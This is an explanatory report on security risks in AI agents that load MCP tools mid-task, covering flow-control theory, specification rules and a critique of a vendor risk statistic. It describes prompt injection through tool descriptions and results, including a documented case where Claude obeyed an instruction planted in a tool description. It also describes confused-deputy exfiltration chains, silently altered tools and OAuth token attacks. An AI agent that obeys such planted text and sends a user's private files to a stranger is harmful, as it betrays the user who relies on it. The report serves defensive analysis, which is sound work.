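# Unreviewed data and permission pathways in AI agents that load tools while running

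## How agents load tools while running, and what gets reviewed

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads text, chooses an action, reads the result and repeats until it has finished a task. Its actions are calls to tools, which are functions the model invokes by name, such as a web search or an email sender. A programmer can fix the set of tools in advance, but many agents in 2026 also find and load tools while they work, sometimes from catalogues with thousands of entries. When an agent loads a new tool, it may already have access to private files and permission to send email. The worry is that data, passwords or instructions can then pass between components along routes that nobody has reviewed.

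### One tool, from discovery to use

The model only produces text. A surrounding application called the host, such as Claude Desktop or ChatGPT, acts on some of that text. At each step the host assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: the developer's instructions, the conversation, the descriptions of available tools and the results of earlier calls. The model then outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments. If the output is a tool call, the host carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

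Hosts commonly load outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A tool server is a program that offers tools to hosts, and it can run on the user's machine or on the internet. Inside the host, a separate component called a client handles the connection to each server. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, put the number of MCP servers at nearly 60,000 within 16 months of the standard's release.

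Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the official specification, defines the two main requests, one to list tools and one to call them. The client first requests a server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool expects. It may add annotations, short labels such as "read-only". The host places these definitions in the model's context. When the model selects a tool and fills in its arguments, the client sends the tool's name and the arguments in a second request. The server runs the tool and returns text, images or structured data, which the client passes to the model. A server can also respond to a call by first requesting more input. If its list of tools changes, the server can notify subscribed clients, which then fetch the list again. Since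 the July 2026 revision, which introduced what the Model Context Protocol (2026) project calls a stateless core, each request is self-contained.

Text from the server reaches the model before anyone has called a tool. Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a 2025 security blog post, documents that in Claude Desktop, the names and descriptions of a server's tools were in the model's instructions once the user had enabled the server. The blogger then added a harmless request to one tool's description, asking the model to make a joke and not use the tool afterwards. Claude made the joke and never called the tool.

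That is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in a tool's description or result as if the user had written it. Language models follow instructions in what they read, and they cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from someone else's. Web pages and emails can also carry such text. MCP did not create the problem, since the same author got a similar result from ChatGPT's older way of connecting to outside services, which also gave the model tool descriptions.

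To keep servers apart, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should receive only the information it needs and should be unable to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The host keeps the full history and merges what all the servers return, and the protocol's documentation leaves each application to decide how to manage that merged context. Material can therefore still pass between two unconnected servers, because the model reads a result from one and writes part of it into the arguments for the other. Hou and colleagues describe arguments going out to each server's tools and results coming back toward the model, and they treat both flows as security problems even where every party is honest.

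### Four kinds of loading

In the oldest arrangement, the closed list, a developer writes the tools into the agent, and the list doesn't change until the next release. Anyone can read the whole list before the agent runs to see what the agent can do and which tools might pass data to which others.

Users can also add servers themselves. Anthropic's directory listed more than 950 MCP servers, which it calls connectors, by July 2026, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Users can also bypass the directory and connect a server directly if they have its address. When users add servers, the host's developer no longer knows the full set of tools in a conversation, though the user has at least chosen each server.

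Tool search is more recent and was introduced to save tokens, the word fragments that models process. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the definitions from five common servers can take up about 55,000 tokens before the model has done any work, and Claude chooses tools less accurately when it has more than 30 to 50 available. The host therefore leaves most definitions out of the context and gives the model a search function. The model describes what it needs, and the search compares that description with the names, descriptions and arguments in the catalogue. By default it returns up to five matches, whose full definitions are then added to the context. Anthropic says this typically saves over 85 percent of the tokens that definitions would otherwise use. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool does much the same once a user has connected roughly 30 tools, and any tool it loads stays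 loaded for the rest of the conversation.

An agent that loads tools while running can often load only those the application has already supplied. On Anthropic's interface, the application must send the full definition of every tool with every request, including the tools it has held back, and a search result that refers to a tool outside that list causes an error. The search affects when the model reads a definition, but doesn't change the set of tools. OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a hosted mode that works the same way, searching tools the developer declared in advance. It also describes a second mode, in which the developer's own application performs the search and can return tools that were absent from the original request. OpenAI calls this an advanced workflow and warns developers to check the schemas and expose only definitions they trust.

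Docker, a company that makes software for packaging and running programs, goes further. Its *Dynamic MCP* gives the agent one tool for searching a catalogue of servers and another for adding a server to the current conversation, which Docker's software then installs and runs. Docker notes that the agent can only add servers already in the catalogue, but a server the user never picked can still start running partway through a task. "Loading at run time" can therefore mean either reading a definition that somebody had already supplied or adding a new component, and an argument about one may not hold for the other.

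Skills and plugins make up the fourth kind. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the model reads when a task calls for it. A plugin is a package. According to OpenAI, plugins for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex can contain MCP connections, skills or both. An order to the model looks out of place in a tool's description, which is supposed to describe the tool. But a skill consists of orders to the model, so telling a bad skill from a good one requires judging what the orders are for.

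### What each check inspects

A new server can pass several checks before it enters a conversation, starting with the registry listing. The official MCP Registry stores metadata about servers, including where to find the program and how to start it. It verifies that a publisher owns the domain or GitHub account in the server's name, but a listing establishes very little about what the server does. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that the registry leaves code scanning to the package registries that host the programs and to the marketplaces that reuse its data. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises consumers to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware when they find it, but they keep servers with security vulnerabilities.

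Companies review submissions to their own directories more closely. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it with the label "Community". A smaller number go on to a slower review in which people test every tool, and these can earn the label "Verified". A developer must not combine reading and writing in one tool, and every description must match what the tool does. A description fails if it contains hidden instructions, directs Claude to call tools the user did not ask for, or interferes with Claude's use of other tools. These last rules cover more than the tool's own function, but they apply only to its text. Anthropic does not review servers that users add by address, and its *Connector verification* reminds users that a connector's developer can change its tools at any time.

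The user then decides whether to install the server. At this point the user mainly sees the server's name, perhaps a review label, and the permissions the server requests on an outside account. In March the Model Context Protocol (2026) project observed on its blog that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed and draw no finer distinctions afterwards.

Organisations can narrow the choice of tools before it reaches the user. Docker's *MCP Catalog Tool* accepts a list of permitted servers and checks a server's identity against it, so the agent can't find or enable any server that isn't listed. If the list is empty, the agent can choose any server in the built-in selection. Claude's business customers can have an administrator authorise a connector once for everybody, so employees find it already connected when they first log in.

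The last check is the prompt before a call, the only one that happens when real data is about to move. Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any call and that the client show the values it is about to send. It does not recommend showing where those values came from. Hosts also skip many prompts. In Claude, tools labeled read-only can run without confirmation, while destructive tools always trigger a prompt. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose to be prompted every time, before changes, or only before important changes. A tool is correctly labeled "read-only" if it does not modify its environment, even if it receives a great deal of data through its arguments.

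Nearly all of this review covers individual components. A person or program examines one server, one description or one call and decides whether it is acceptable. Reviewing a pathway would mean working out where material from a tool can end up, and what can reach that tool, given everything else the agent holds. The Model Context Protocol project gives the example of a tool that searches email, which it says cannot be called safe or dangerous without knowing what other tools the agent has. It describes risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server". A directory reviewer cannot assess that risk because the session does not exist yet.

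### An invoice tool in the middle of a task

Suppose a freelance designer asks an assistant to bill a client by email. The assistant can read web pages, read the designer's private files and send email. The designer's hours are in a spreadsheet, and the client's billing rules are on the client's website. The assistant reads both but can't lay out an invoice properly, so it searches a catalogue and loads a formatting tool from a server the designer has never heard of. The tool has passed every check described above, and it deserved to pass.

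A remote server receives only the arguments, not the rest of the conversation. But the model fills in those arguments from a context that now holds the whole spreadsheet and the client's page. The schema will reasonably include fields for names, amounts and bank details. If it also has a free-text field for notes, the model determines what goes there. The tool changes nothing on the designer's computer, so it counts as read-only, and in Claude the call could go through without a permission prompt. A local server is a program on the designer's machine, and unless the host confines it, it can open any file her account can open, regardless of the arguments.

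The assistant receives the tool's name and description first, then its results, error messages and any requests for further input. All of this text enters the same context as the spreadsheet. The formatter can also pass on text it did not write. If the client's page contains a sentence worded as an instruction, and the model copies it into the notes, the sentence comes back inside the finished invoice, where it looks like the output of a tool the assistant chose itself.

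The formatter has only the permissions its operator or the designer gave it, which may be very few and don't include access to the mailbox. But the assistant does have access to the mailbox, and text from the formatter reaches the assistant's model. If that text leads the model to send the spreadsheet to a stranger, the host registers only a permitted program using a permitted tool. Security engineers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority induces a program that legitimately has it to use it on their behalf.

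Data, credentials and instructions all travel along these routes, but they behave differently. Data, such as the hours and the bank details, moves whenever the model copies it. Credentials, the keys and tokens that prove a right of access, mostly stay outside the context because the client attaches them to its requests without involving the model. They can still enter the context if the assistant opens a file that contains a key, or if a server gives the model an identifier for a shopping basket or a browser session and expects it back with the next call. According to Model Context Protocol, if such a server has no login, the identifier works as a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it, and it sits in the context as an ordinary string. Instructions need not be secret or valuable, and a filter that looks for bank details will let them through, but they can cause data and credentials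 to move.

Much of this would be just as true if the designer had installed the formatter a year ago, and some of it would be true without the formatter. The programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which the Model Context Protocol project adopts in its post, is a set of three conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The designer's assistant met all three before it loaded anything, since a hostile web page could already have steered it into mailing out her files. The project thinks the protocol adds to this risk by making such chains easy to assemble.

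The model chose to load the formatter mid-task, partly because of a description written by the tool's developer. That description entered a context that already held private figures and a stranger's web page. Nobody who approved the mail tool or the file reader could have considered the formatter alongside them. It is unclear how much these differences matter, so any finding about agents and their tools needs a separate assessment of how much loading at run time adds to the risk of having several tools.

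## Theory: why approving each tool does not approve their combinations

In a graph of an agent's tools, each tool is a point, and an arrow runs from one tool to another wherever material from the first can end up in the arguments of the second. An ordinary program has few arrows because a programmer has to write every connection. An agent's tools share one context, so every tool has an arrow to every other unless the host prevents it. Nine tools have 9 × 8 = 72 arrows. A tenth adds 18 more, nine in each direction, as soon as the host gives the model its definition.

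Most of these arrows don't matter, such as one that carries a weather forecast to a calendar. Marking the tools by Willison's three conditions for data theft helps identify the arrows that could matter. Intake tools bring in text that strangers can write, private readers open things the user would not publish, and senders carry data to an outside party. Theft by prompt injection needs all three marks, but one tool can have several. For example, an inbox tool has the first two because the inbox is private and strangers can write to it.

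### Counting the combinations

Suppose an agent has three intake tools (for web pages, product reviews and support tickets), four tools that read private data (files, a calendar, customer records and the accounts), and two that send data out (by email or to an outside chat channel). That gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations with one tool of each kind.

Partway through a task, the agent loads a tool that opens any web address. This is an intake tool, since anyone can write a web page. It is also a sender, because the model can write data into an address, and requesting that address delivers it to whoever runs the site. The agent now has four intake tools, four private readers and three senders, which makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations. Of the 24 new ones, eight use the new tool only to bring in text and twelve use it only to send. In the remaining four, the new tool both brings in the stranger's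 instruction and sends out the data. A tool that only took in text would have added only the first eight.

An agent that held all ten tools from the start would have the same 48 combinations, but loading the tenth one late changes what a reviewer could have known. Without its two senders, the same agent has 3 × 4 × 0 = 0 combinations before it loads the web tool, and a careful reviewer might approve it for that reason. Once it loads the web tool, it has 4 × 4 × 1 = 16. The reviewer made no mistake about any of the first seven tools, and the web tool may work as described.

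Data can leak by accident through fewer tools than theft requires, because no outsider has to be involved. For example, the model might paste one customer's records into an email to another. This takes only one tool that reads private data and one that sends data out. The original agent has 4 × 2 = 8 such pairs, and adding the web tool as a third sender raises that to 4 × 3 = 12.

### Why a possible leak may not be a likely one

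These combinations can lead to theft only if an attacker gets text to the agent and the model follows the instructions in it. The tool that reads private data must have access to something worth stealing, and the tool that sends data must be able to reach a destination the attacker can read. A mail tool restricted to the user's own address can't do that. If the host shows a prompt, the user may also refuse the call. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, draws such chains as a graph in which each arrow is labelled with the attacker's technique and the conditions it depends on, so that a defender can see where to break the chain. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, which is a sensible rule for system design but doesn't estimate how often models follow such instructions.

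Doubling the number of combinations doesn't double the danger, because they share one model and one user and so tend to succeed or fail together. Some combinations are also the reason for having the agent. When the designer's assistant reads a client's billing rules, opens her hours and emails the invoice, it uses an intake tool, a private reader and a sender. A thief would use the same three kinds of tools. Counting combinations doesn't separate the invoice from the theft, which differ in what data goes to whom and on whose instruction.

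Security researchers ran into this difficulty long before there were agents. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) complained that tracing every potential flow to its end leaves analysts with many cases that cannot occur but still need analysing. A list of 48 combinations is a small example. The count is useful mainly when it is zero or when one new tool raises it sharply.

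### When separate approvals do add up

A system can sometimes be approved part by part. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) sets out conditions under which this works. Denning objected that most access controls restrict who may open a file but not where its contents can go afterwards. In her model, every file, variable and user has a security class, and a rule specifies which classes may flow into which others. When a program combines information from several sources, the result takes a class high enough to cover all of them. In one of her examples, the classes are sets of labels for medical, financial and criminal records. A document that draws on medical and financial records carries both labels and may flow only to places that also have both.

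The "lattice" in her title is the structure these classes form. Any two classes have a lowest class that both may flow into, and a highest class that may flow into both. If a program computes something from the values a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the operation is safe only if the combined class of a₁ to aₙ may flow into the class of b.

Denning's rule must also be transitive, so if class A may flow into class B and B may flow into C, then A may flow into C. She showed that under such a rule, any sequence of operations is secure if each operation is secure. Approving tools individually is therefore enough to approve their combinations, provided each approval checks a flow and all of them use the same classes. A directory reviewer who confirms that a formatter's description is accurate has not checked a flow, so the result does not apply to that approval.

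To apply this to an agent, the host would have to label the context according to everything the model has read. Once the designer's assistant has opened her bank details, the whole context counts as private, and so does anything the model writes from it, even a sentence about the weather. The label can only become more restrictive during a session, unless the host starts a fresh context or has a trusted way to separate out the harmless parts. Data can also leak without being copied. Denning distinguished explicit flows, where a program transfers data, from implicit flows, where a program's choice depends on the data. If an assistant sends reminders only to clients who haven't paid, each reminder discloses something about the accounts, even though it contains no figures from them.

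Goguen and Meseguer defined security by what an observer can see. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group sees. In principle, one could test this by deleting the first group's commands from every possible command sequence and checking whether the second group's outputs change. Formally, noninterference requires wᵤ = P_G(w)ᵤ for every sequence w and every user u in the second group, where wᵤ is what u sees after w, and P_G(w) is w with the commands of the first group, G, deleted.

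The invoice fails this test, as it should, because the client would get a different bill if the assistant never read the designer's hours. A usable policy therefore has to permit some interference and specify the route. For example, it could let the hours affect the invoice and let the invoice go to the client, but not let the spreadsheet itself go to the client. Goguen and Meseguer allowed for such policies by not assuming that flows are transitive. But Denning relied on transitivity to approve operations one at a time, so anyone who wants the more realistic policy has to check whole routes again.

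*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines what happens when two systems that are each secure are connected. A small example shows how the connected systems can leak information. Two programs receive private messages. Each program also sends out dummy messages at random and publishes whether the total number of messages it has handled, in and out, is odd or even. Neither program reveals anything by itself, because the dummies make odd and even equally likely whether or not a private message arrived. But if the programs are connected so that each sends all its dummies to the other, every dummy adds one to both totals and no longer hides anything. If one program then publishes "odd" and the other "even", an onlooker knows that at least one private message has come in from outside.

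This leak needs traffic in both directions. If the second program sent its dummies somewhere else, they would still hide its total. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's general conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback between the parts. They also gave a method of composing systems that preserves noninterference when there is feedback. McCullough's own answer was a stricter property called restrictiveness. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes this property as composable, meaning that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system.

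Each tool result in an agent shapes later calls, which may include calls to the same tool. This feedback puts agents in the harder case, although the theorems apply only to parts that meet an exact definition of security, and passing a directory review doesn't establish that a tool meets one. Showing that each tool is secure by itself is enough only if the security property still holds when the tools are combined.

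### A correct program that became wrong

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and so that it could save them, the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in its home directory. That directory also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

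Hardy looked for a faulty line of code and could not find one. The compiler was supposed to write where the user told it to. It could hardly have checked for the directory's name, because the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code. The code became wrong when the staff added the licence, and to notice that, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. An agent that loads tools at run time goes through the same change repeatedly, because each new tool alters what the old ones can be used for.

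According to Hardy, the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not specify which it was using. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rule for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for one output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics, so a file name typed by a user would never give it access to the bills.

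An agent can act under permissions from many more parties than the compiler did. In one task, it may use the designer's permission on her mailbox, a client's permission on a shared folder and a developer's key to a payment service. Capabilities could narrow each of these, for example by letting the agent write to one client without giving it the whole mailbox. They would not fully prevent it from using the wrong permission. The compiler already distinguished the statistics file from the debugging file and lacked only a way to express that distinction. A language model may fail to identify whose instruction it is following, and if it holds two capabilities, hostile text can still lead it to use the wrong one.

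### Undecidable in general, easy for ten tools

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves a theorem about permissions, which it models as a table with a row for each active party, such as a running program, and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell lists the party's rights to that thing, such as the right to read it or own it. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys a row or column. One command in the paper lets the owner of a file give a friend the right to read it.

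A right "leaks" when a command enters it in a cell that did not have it before. Leaks are often harmless, as when someone shares a file. To ask whether a right can reach somebody who should never have it, Harrison and colleagues suggested first removing the trusted parties from the table. They proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every protection system.

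Harrison and colleagues' proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape has its own row, a right in that row records the cell's symbol, and ownership keeps the cells in order. The commands copy the machine's moves and create a new row whenever it needs more tape. One chosen right leaks if, and only if, the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict this for every machine, so no algorithm can predict the leak for every table. The same construction gives a single protection system for which no algorithm can decide, for every starting table, whether the right leaks.

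The proof depends on great freedom in writing commands and on an unlimited supply of new rows. With less freedom the question gets easier:

- If each command makes only one change to the table, an algorithm can decide whether a right leaks. Harrison and colleagues admitted that such systems are not very realistic.
- If no command can create anything, the question is again decidable, but the worst cases probably take exponential time.
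- In the take-grant model, parties can take rights from others, grant them, create new things and give up rights, all by a few fixed rules. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a security textbook, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with a system from 1976 in which the time to decide grows only in proportion to the system's size.

The take-grant model allows creation, so creation alone doesn't make the question undecidable. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and repaired two mistakes in the original paper, one in the proof about how hard the single-change case is and another in an argument connecting two versions of the leak question. The main theorem still holds.

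A particular agent with ten known tools can still be checked. A program can sort the tools into intake tools, private readers and senders, and if no group is empty, multiply the group sizes to count the possible combinations. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for every possible system. The paper that proved it says the result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, and Denning called it mainly of theoretical interest the same year. The theorem also concerns access rights, while much of what an agent can leak is data it is allowed to read.

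Loading tools from a closed catalogue makes little difference. The catalogue can be checked in advance without examining every selection, because a selection contains a dangerous combination only if it contains the tools that make it up. A catalogue of 100 tools allows about 10³⁰ selections, but there are at most 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 ways to fill the three roles. However, a large catalogue will almost certainly contain a dangerous combination, so confirming that one exists doesn't help anyone choose tools. Checking each tool as it loads against those the agent already has is more informative. This may be the only option for an open catalogue, which has no list to check in advance.

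The theorem is more relevant when an agent can write its own tools, start other agents and give them permissions, since that resembles a table that keeps growing. Real machines are finite, so the question is still decidable in principle, but answering it may be very slow. Marking the tools correctly is usually the first obstacle, because a reviewer who can't see a remote server's code doesn't know where it forwards the data. A correct mark can also become wrong if a tool's behavior silently changes under the same name.

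### Does risk rise from 9 to 92 percent?

The best-known attempt to measure the risk of combining tools comes from Pynt, which sells API security products. Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* examined popular MCP setups taken from public documentation and open-source projects. Pynt (2025) reported that 72 percent had a sensitive capability, such as access to files or cloud services, 13 percent accepted input from untrusted sources, and 9 percent had both traits, which it rated as high risk. The rated risk rose from 9 percent with one server to 92 percent with ten.

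*MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that Yosef had not disclosed his formula. An obvious candidate comes from basic probability. It assumes that a user picks n servers independently, and that the combination is high risk if at least one takes in untrusted text and at least one has a sensitive capability, whether or not they are the same server. The chance of a high-risk combination is then 1, minus the chance that no server takes in untrusted text, minus the chance that none has a sensitive capability, plus the chance that none has either trait.

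As the announcement is worded, the 72 percent with a sensitive capability and the 13 percent with untrusted input both include the 9 percent with both traits. That leaves 24 percent with neither, and the formula is 1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ. This does not give Pynt's results, which require treating the three rates as separate groups: 72 percent with only a sensitive capability, 13 percent with only untrusted input and 9 percent with both, leaving 6 percent with neither. The formula then becomes 1 − 0.78ⁿ − 0.19ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ.

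| Servers | Pynt's figure | Rates overlapping, as announced | Rates as separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% | 92% |

The last column matches Pynt's figures at every point, so this is very probably the calculation behind the headline. But for the calculation to be right, 81 percent of the servers must have had a sensitive capability and 22 percent must have taken in untrusted input, which contradicts the announcement. Pynt either described its rates wrongly or used them wrongly in the calculation. If the description is correct, the figure for ten servers should be 75 percent.

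Treating servers as independent is a bigger assumption than the choice of formula, because people choose servers to do a job. Someone who installs a web scraper may well want a tool that runs code on the results, which would raise the true figure. A team that connects ten internal databases, however, may have no untrusted input. A sample of popular setups also can't show which of them people use together.

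The 92 percent figure is the calculated share of ten-server combinations in which both traits are present somewhere. It is not the chance that an attack succeeds, because the calculation leaves out attackers, approval prompts and whether the model obeys. VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability* nevertheless reported it as a probability of exploitation. Pynt had invited that reading by warning in *State of MCP Security* that ten plugins push "the exploitation risk to 92%". Pynt has an interest in the larger number because it sells a product for finding risky combinations of agents and tools, and its research page offers the full report on request beside an invitation to book a demonstration. Pynt also says it saw working attacks, including a crafted Slack message that led an agent to run commands on a computer. Those cases would show that such chains can work, but not how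 often they do.

The claim is right only that risk rises as servers are added. With three or more servers, at least one nearly always has a sensitive capability, so the rest of the rise comes almost entirely from the growing chance that one of them takes in text from strangers. Based on Pynt's rates, then, it is usually most useful to check whether outsiders can write what a new server returns.

The calculation does not depend on when the servers were added, so ten installed a year ago score the same as ten loaded this afternoon. But independence is even harder to defend for tools loaded at run time, because an agent searches for whatever tools its current task lacks. An agent that has already read a stranger's web page and opened the customer records may next search for a tool that can send data.

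## Specifications: what the Model Context Protocol lets pass between components

The MCP specification has rules for the messages between a host and each server. It leaves the host to control what the model passes from one server's results into another's arguments.

The specification uses words in capitals to show how binding each rule is. A program that breaks a MUST does not comply. Developers may depart from a SHOULD for a good reason, and a MAY is optional. In the 28 July 2026 revision, the mandatory rules mainly protect credentials. For most other things that pass between tools, the specification makes recommendations.

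### What a client can miss between two readings of a list

The Model Context Protocol now forbids servers from varying their list of tools by connection or changing it as a side effect of another request. A compliant server can't show a harmless list on the connection a reviewer uses and a longer one on the next. It may still vary the list by the caller's credentials, for example to omit tools the caller has no permission to use, so a reviewer and a designer with different accounts may see different tools. Each request should also name the client application, but the rule doesn't specify whether the list may depend on that name.

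The list may also change. Each list now comes with a lifetime in milliseconds, during which the client should treat its saved copy as fresh. Model Context Protocol describes the lifetime as an estimate, and the server may change the list before it runs out. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) lets the client keep using an expired copy if fetching a new one fails. The same page discourages clients from fetching the list on a timer, so they normally check its age only when they next need it. For servers built with the official Python library, Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* gives a default lifetime of zero, which makes a list stale as soon as it arrives, but clients can choose whether to respect any lifetime.

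The Model Context Protocol allows but does not require servers to notify clients when their list of tools changes, and only subscribed clients receive these notices. The example notice in the specification includes the subscription's identifier but does not identify which tool changed. To find out, a client has to fetch the list again and compare it with an old copy. The specification's tools page does not require the client to make that comparison or to ask the user for approval again.

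Suppose the designer's assistant reads the invoice formatter's list at 10:00, and the list has a lifetime of five minutes. At 10:01 the operator installs a new version that keeps a copy of every invoice, and changes the description to match. When the assistant calls the tool at 10:03, the model still reads the old description from the saved list, but the call goes to the new program. The call contains the tool's name and arguments, but doesn't identify which version of the description the model read. If the operator restores the old version at 10:04, the list the assistant reads at 10:06 matches the first one. A subscribed client would have received notice of the change at 10:01, if the server sent it.

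The saved copy therefore protects the model from altered text for a few minutes, but it does not protect the invoice. If an operator changes the program but not its description, the tool list stays the same and there is no change to announce. The new revision also puts the name of the called tool in a separate header, so a gateway can allow or block the call without reading the whole message. But a gateway that checks only names will let a silently changed tool through, because its name is still the same.

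The security practitioner Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can change its descriptions at will, or on a timer, without any action by the user. A local server usually comes as a package, so the user has to install an update before its descriptions can change. That gives users and their software a chance to inspect the changes, although Schneider thinks few do.

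### A token's route from login to use

Now suppose the assistant loads a remote server that keeps the designer's accounts and requires a login. MCP takes its login procedure from OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act on a person's account with another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps, which are roughly these:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The accounts server refuses it and returns the address of a document about how to log in.
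2. The document names an authorization server, which is the service that issues tokens and may belong to another company. The client fetches that service's own description and records its identity, called the issuer.
3. The client obtains an ID for itself, unless it already has one, and opens the designer's browser at the authorization server. Its request names the accounts server as the place where it will use the token.
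4. The designer approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a code and, if it follows the recommendation, the issuer's name.
5. The client checks that name against its record and exchanges the code for an access token, naming the accounts server again.
6. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the accounts server.

None of these steps involves the model, but the first two open a pathway because, before anyone calls a tool, the client fetches addresses that the new server has supplied. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious server can supply addresses inside the client's network, including those of services that hand out cloud credentials. Error messages may carry some of the responses back. Clients should refuse private addresses, but this is only a recommendation.

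Naming the accounts server in steps 3 and 5 binds the token to that server. The Model Context Protocol requires every server to reject tokens meant for another server. If the formatter also has a login, its operator receives a token each time the assistant calls it, but can't use that token to open the designer's accounts. The client must also not send the formatter any token issued by another server's authorization server.

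The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states that a token can be bound to a server only if the authorization server supports it, but clients must name the target server either way. Login is optional in MCP. The larger gap, which Denning saw in ordinary access controls, is that permission to read data doesn't limit where the data goes next. Once the assistant has used its token to read the accounts, the figures are in the context, and the model can copy them into a call to the formatter, whose operator never needs a token for the accounts.

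A token also carries scopes, the specific permissions it grants. If the server doesn't specify which scopes a client needs, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use. When a later call needs more, the server refuses it and names the missing scopes, and the client requests a new token with the old and new scopes combined. An agent's permissions can therefore grow during a task, as its list of tools can. *Security Best Practices* lists as a common mistake changing what a scope permits without giving it a new version. The scope then permits something different from what the user approved.

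### Why a server must not pass a token on

Many servers are front ends for other services. The accounts server, for example, might fetch the designer's transactions from her bank, and its developer might have it accept a token meant for the bank and forward it. The Model Context Protocol forbids this practice, which is known as token passthrough.

When the request reaches the bank, the bank may treat it as coming from the accounts server, which it trusts, or assume that the accounts server has already checked the token. If the server has not checked it, someone with a stolen token can send requests through the server and exploit that trust. This makes the bank a confused deputy. The bank's logs may also name the wrong party, which makes the theft harder to investigate. An accounts server that follows the rules acts as the bank's client and gets its own token from the bank.

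Even then, a different kind of confused deputy is possible. Suppose the accounts server uses one fixed ID with the bank for every application that connects to it. The designer approves that ID once, and the bank saves her consent in a browser cookie. An attacker registers a new application with the accounts server, using a return address the attacker controls, and sends the designer a link that starts a login. When she opens it, the bank finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, so her earlier approval is applied to an application she never approved. The accounts server then sends its authorization code to the attacker, who can exchange it for access in her name. The Model Context Protocol requires servers in this position to ask for consent separately for each application before they involve the outside service, and to accept only the exact return address that the application registered.

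The July revision adds a rule about the credentials that identify the client application, which are an ID and sometimes a secret. They are separate from the token that represents the user's permission. A server can change the document from step 2 so that it names a different authorization server. If the client sent its existing secret there, the new authorization server would receive a secret that still worked at the old one. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* therefore requires a client to store these credentials under their issuer's name and never use them with another issuer. When the authorization server changes, the client must register again, or should show an error if a developer arranged the credentials in advance. The rule exempts IDs that are the public address of a document about the application, because they reveal nothing secret.

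The issuer's name in step 4 guards against a related attack, in which an attacker runs one authorization server and gets the client to send it a code from a legitimate one. This check matters more for an agent that keeps adding servers, since each may bring an authorization server new to the client. But the specification only recommends that legitimate authorization servers include their name. If a server omits its name and has never announced that it would include it, the client continues without the check. According to Model Context Protocol, a later revision is expected to make the name compulsory. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that supports MCP, notes that OAuth developers have known the ideas behind the July changes for years.

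### Local servers and their keys

A local server does not use this procedure. The client starts the server as a program on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it directly. Under the Model Context Protocol, such servers should take their credentials from the environment, which usually means environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts. For example, the user might paste a key for the bank into the client's settings, and the client would pass it to the server at launch.

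| | Remote server with a login | Local server |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A token from an authorization server | Often a key the user has copied from somewhere |
| Where it works | At one server, if the authorization server supports binding | Wherever the service behind the key accepts it |
| Access to the user's machine | Only what the client sends | The client's own privileges, unless the host confines the server |
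| What the user approves | Scopes, on a consent page | A command, if the client displays one |

The protocol's binding rules don't apply to a key like this. A local server can send it anywhere the machine's network settings allow. The server has the client's privileges, so it may also be able to read the file where the client stores keys for other servers. A service can limit a key, for example to reading only, but it does so outside MCP. Model Context Protocol recommends running local servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network, and letting users grant more access when a server needs it.

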